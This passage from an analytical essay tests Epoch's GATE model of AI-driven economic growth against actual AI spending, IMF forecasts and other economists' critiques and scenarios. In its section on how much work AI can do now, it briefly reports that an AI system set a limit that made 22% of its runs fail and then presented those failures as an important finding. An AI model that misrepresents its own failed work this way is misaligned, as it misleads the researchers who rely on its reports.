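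The $828 billion is about 0.75% of the $110 trillion GATE uses for world output, so the planner's first-year budget is still 30 times larger (calculation). The comparison is rough, but not by anything close to a factor of 30. Some of the $828 billion pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the total leaves out every other company and the salaries of AI researchers.

The growth projection in GATE's default run can't be checked until 2027 is over, but it is almost 20 percentage points above the IMF's forecast for that year. The IMF's October forecasts, summarised in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), put world economic growth at 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025.

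AI is already affecting these figures. The IMF expects strong AI investment to offset much of the damage from war in the Middle East and from oil at more than $100 a barrel. This boost comes from building AI, which creates demand for chips and construction, and it goes largely to countries that supply the hardware. GATE has no such effect because its economy always runs at full capacity. Money spent on chips is taken from consumption or other investment, and output rises only when digital workers start producing. The IMF's upgrades therefore provide little evidence on whether digital workers are raising output in the way GATE describes.

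### Epoch's explanations for the missing trillions

Potlogea and Ho asked why nobody was investing $25 trillion if the returns were as high as GATE implies. One possible reason is that AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits they create, but switching on the research wedge hardly changed the model's projected investment for 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go had a larger effect, and the two together cut projected investment from 24% of world output to around 15%. That is still about $16.5 trillion, or 20 times the highest estimate for the five companies in 2026 (calculation).

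The wedge's weak effect may reflect how the wedge is defined more than how investors behave. The wedge reduces the planner's incentive to pay for research but not to buy chips. Real companies can also fail to capture the value of their chips, because competition may force them to sell AI labour for little more than it costs to run.

The other reasons on Epoch's list lie outside the model. Investors may expect regulators to restrict AI or governments to tax unusually high profits. Investors may also not know how much it will cost to automate physical work. They may dislike risks they can't quantify, expect the future to resemble the past, or copy one another. Finally, GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause.

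Financing is another candidate, and the record since 2025 makes it look important. GATE's planner can allocate all the world's output freely, while companies have to pay from their earnings or borrow. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported in June that the largest cloud companies were on course to reach this point by the end of the year. At the end of October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day, partly because of worries about AI spending.

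Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it then kept growing at the past year's rate of 84%, it would pass $25 trillion in a little over five years. At 21% a year, the rate implied by the rise from $828 billion to $1 trillion, it would take about 17 years (calculations).

Potlogea and Ho concluded that the gap should make people at least somewhat more inclined to think that the world invests too little in AI, once they have also weighed the harms AI might cause. But the gap is also evidence against the model, and their essay doesn't show how much of it comes from underinvestment and how much from errors in the model.

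### Putting actual spending into the model

The next table replaces the planner's budget in GATE's published equations with actual spending and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The calculation assumes $450 billion of spending on AI hardware in 2025, $828 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and splits compute evenly between training and running AI. It holds ordinary capital fixed, so the growth figures include only AI's contribution (calculations).

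| | Planner's budget of $25 trillion a year | Actual and forecast spending | Same spending, with training divided among five laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do at the end of 2027 | 42% | 30% | 19% |
| Growth from AI in 2026 | 18% | 6% | none |
| Growth from AI in 2027 | 23% | 13% | 8% |

With the planner's budget, this simple method gives the same 23% for 2027 as Epoch's solver. The exact match must be partly luck, but it suggests the method is accurate enough to be useful.

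Replacing the planner's spending with companies' actual spending lowers GATE's projected growth for 2027 from 23% to only 13%. The planner's higher spending therefore explains about half of the gap between 23% and the IMF's 3.4%, and the rest has to come from the equations that turn compute into work and work into output. The result isn't very sensitive to how much of the companies' spending goes to AI. If only half of it does, growth in 2027 is still about 11% (calculation). Most of the planner's extra spending goes to the adjustment cost, so spending far less reduces compute relatively little.

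The last column tests a suggestion by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed GATE soon after its release in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Competing laboratories duplicate much of each other's training, but GATE counts it all as a single run. Benzell said he would divide the training total by five, the number of leading laboratories, and guessed that this might delay events by only a year. The table supports his guess. Dividing by five also removes the conflict with 2026, when GATE would otherwise have AI adding 6% to an economy that grew by about 3% in total. But the model then predicts 8% growth from AI in 2027, still more than twice the IMF's forecast for total growth.

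### Which errors would persist after full automation

If the error is in the automation function, and AI needs more training than GATE assumes before it can take on new work, then full automation comes later. Growth *after* full automation doesn't depend on how the economy got there, so GATE would still project the plateau.

Benzell and Fradkin both wished that Epoch had thought harder about this function. They said its shape was more or less made up, and that nobody has any idea what the FLOP gap should be, although the results are sensitive to it. They called the curve a sigmoid (an S-shape), but the published version is straight between its two flat ends. When Fradkin changed the gap from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell set the training requirement as high as the interactive version allows and still got 10% world growth in 2030, so he objected that the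 model does not allow for a future without a takeoff.

That objection is slightly overstated, because users can set the uncertainty add-on so that automation stops permanently at, say, 30% of tasks. But GATE's ordinary settings don't produce such a stop.

Slow adoption is a more serious possibility for the later years. Fradkin pointed to research on the "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before measured output rises. In GATE, a digital worker becomes productive as soon as there is compute to run it. If real companies take five or ten years to make use of AI labour, the delay would explain some of the missing growth in 2026 and would probably also slow growth after full automation. AI that can do every task could presumably help companies reorganise, which might shorten the delay, but GATE gives no way to judge by how much.

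The planner's willingness to invest also affects the height of the plateau. The single far-sighted planner was the part of GATE that Benzell disliked most. People close to retirement save differently from the young, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less of it. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. A year earlier, he had advised Tamay Besiroglu to let users choose the saving rate.

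His proposal is easy to try in the simple growth formula, *g* = *sB* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that goes into capital. In calculations without adjustment costs, the planner chooses an *s* of about 70% in both cases below, while the world currently saves about 27%.

| Hardware cost of a composite digital worker | Growth with the planner's saving | Growth with today's saving rate |
|---|---|---|
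| $4,800 | 44% | 4% |
| $480 | 257% | 86% |

With AI trained to the full requirement and computing at 2025 prices, an economy that saved as much as today's would grow at close to the ordinary rate. For growth to reach 30%, a composite digital worker would have to cost about $1,500, compared with $7,100 under the planner (calculation). Because the price of computing in GATE initially falls by more than half each year, investors who save like today's would delay explosive growth by only a couple of years, but they would lower the plateau considerably.

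If a fixed saving rate replaces the planner, investment can't respond to higher returns, which is one of the things *GATE* was meant to add to earlier models. Real investors do respond, as the 84% rise in a year shows. They may also need less foresight after full automation, when a digital worker could earn back its cost within months. In 2025, by contrast, the planner spends trillions on returns that arrive years later.

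Even if someone could explain the whole miss, the long-run results would lack direct support. The American Enterprise Institute essay *Transformative growth with AI is likely* warns that economists' simplifying assumptions become less trustworthy the further they take a model from the setting it was designed for. GATE's production function describes economies in which people do most of the work and output grows by a few per cent a year. Perfectly accurate projections for 2025 and 2026 would hardly have tested it in an economy with a thousand digital workers for every human. Benzell tried the interactive version beyond full automation and thought that its GDP growth figures no longer meant anything.

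Both hosts still liked parts of GATE, including its separation of training from runtime compute and its way of counting AI workers, and regarded it as a useful bridge between technologists and economists. But they didn't believe its forecast, and put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand.

### The case against double-digit growth soon

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

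They begin by asking readers how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, before thinking about growth rates. An answer of "twice as rich" implies growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. At GATE's 23%, world output would grow 22-fold in 15 years (calculation).

This is a good check on careless forecasts, but it relies on intuitions formed in slow-growing economies. Several East Asian countries sustained growth well above 4.7% for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so they don't show that the richest economies could do the same.

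Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. A textbook growth model will produce it if machines replace labour, for the same reason GATE does. They object that such models depend on five assumptions that are unlikely to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates, instead of shifting to those that still need human labour or scarce materials.
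- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

GATE makes the first four of these assumptions in some form. Its planner treats all households as one, so the model leaves out the possibility that workers who lose their wages will stop buying things. The writer Martin Ford has long argued that they would. According to *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, he reasoned that the people who depend on jobs for their income are the same people who buy what the economy produces. Investment could replace some of that demand, as AI construction is doing now, but companies presumably won't build factories forever without customers.

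The fifth assumption on the list isn't necessary, because GATE reaches explosive growth with general technology held constant and AI doing no research directly. Once every task is automated, the model also doesn't need people to keep spending on automated goods, unless they insist on human labour or run into scarce materials. Explosive growth depends mostly on the first assumption, which Moll and Imas reject only for the next 10 to 15 years.

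That leaves Moll and Imas closer to Epoch than their headline suggests. Potlogea and Ho criticised people who would put the chance that growth exceeds 30% at some point this century below 1% or above 99%. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and they say the uncertainty about their own numbers is enormous.

Moll has also bet money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose a total of $240,000 if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they win $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. These stakes are fair if the chance of such growth is 20% (calculation). Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. The bet is about how soon fast growth comes, so a win for Moll would be compatible with GATE's results after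 full automation.

### Fast growth without full automation

Another group of economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reached double-digit growth with a model that shares almost nothing with GATE except its basic structure of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes their three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

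| Scenario | US output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so ordinary growth in 2026 and 2027 wouldn't rule out the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

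GATE calculates AI capability from investment, whereas the model by Korinek and colleagues takes it as an input. Users set the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people adopt it and how much it improves each task, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. This avoids GATE's mistake about investment, but it also means the model can't show whether anyone would pay for the AI in its extreme scenario.

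Some of its other assumptions are stricter than GATE's. Tasks complement one another more strongly, equivalent to a ρ of −1 instead of −0.65. Work done by AI is an imperfect substitute for the same work done by a person. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and AI doesn't affect physical work. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks.

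The paper's extreme scenario resembles GATE B, in which growth reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. The similarity is weak confirmation, since both models use the same mathematics to combine complementary tasks. But the scenario does show that growth can be rapid before full automation without GATE's planner or AI that improves itself. That growth depends on rapid automation, which the paper's model takes as an input. Moll and Imas read the paper as support for their side, because only its extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth.

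The paper can't test GATE's plateau. Its projections stop at 2030, largely because the authors don't model robots, and the supply of capital in its model follows a fixed schedule that doesn't distinguish computers from other machines. Even in its most extreme scenario, people still do more than half of cognitive work, so the economy can never simply build more labour.

### How much work AI can do now

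GATE's automated share would be the best quantity for comparing the model with the present, but nobody measures it directly. In a narrower test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading AI systems tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

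Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In GATE, AI either can do a task as well as a person or can't, so this score doesn't mean an automated share of 65%. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

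The automated share of this set of tasks is therefore close to zero by GATE's definition. But Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them always understates the automated share.

The tasks are also a poor sample of the world's work, because they come from one small research organisation and include nothing physical. Results can be very different on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In Epoch's MirrorCode test of long software projects, some of which would take a human engineer weeks or months, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% without human help. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, which shows how spending more at runtime can buy more ability. GATE allows up to 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute on any task. An ordinary test of office work uses far less, so AI might be able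 to do somewhat more of Epoch's work at a much higher price.

Given actual spending, GATE's equations put the automated share at about 21% by the end of 2026, or about 10% if five laboratories duplicate one another's training (calculation). The starting value is 10%, so the two estimates differ on whether AI has learned to do another tenth of the world's work since 2025. A handful of tasks at one research organisation is too small a sample to show which estimate is closer, but a much larger sample from many occupations could, if researchers scored AI's work on each task as acceptable or not and kept tasks AI had already mastered in the sample.

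Checking the projections would also require recording what employers do once AI can do a task. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart, but Epoch has only partly automated chart-making. In GATE, digital workers would have taken over the work as soon as they were cheaper than people.
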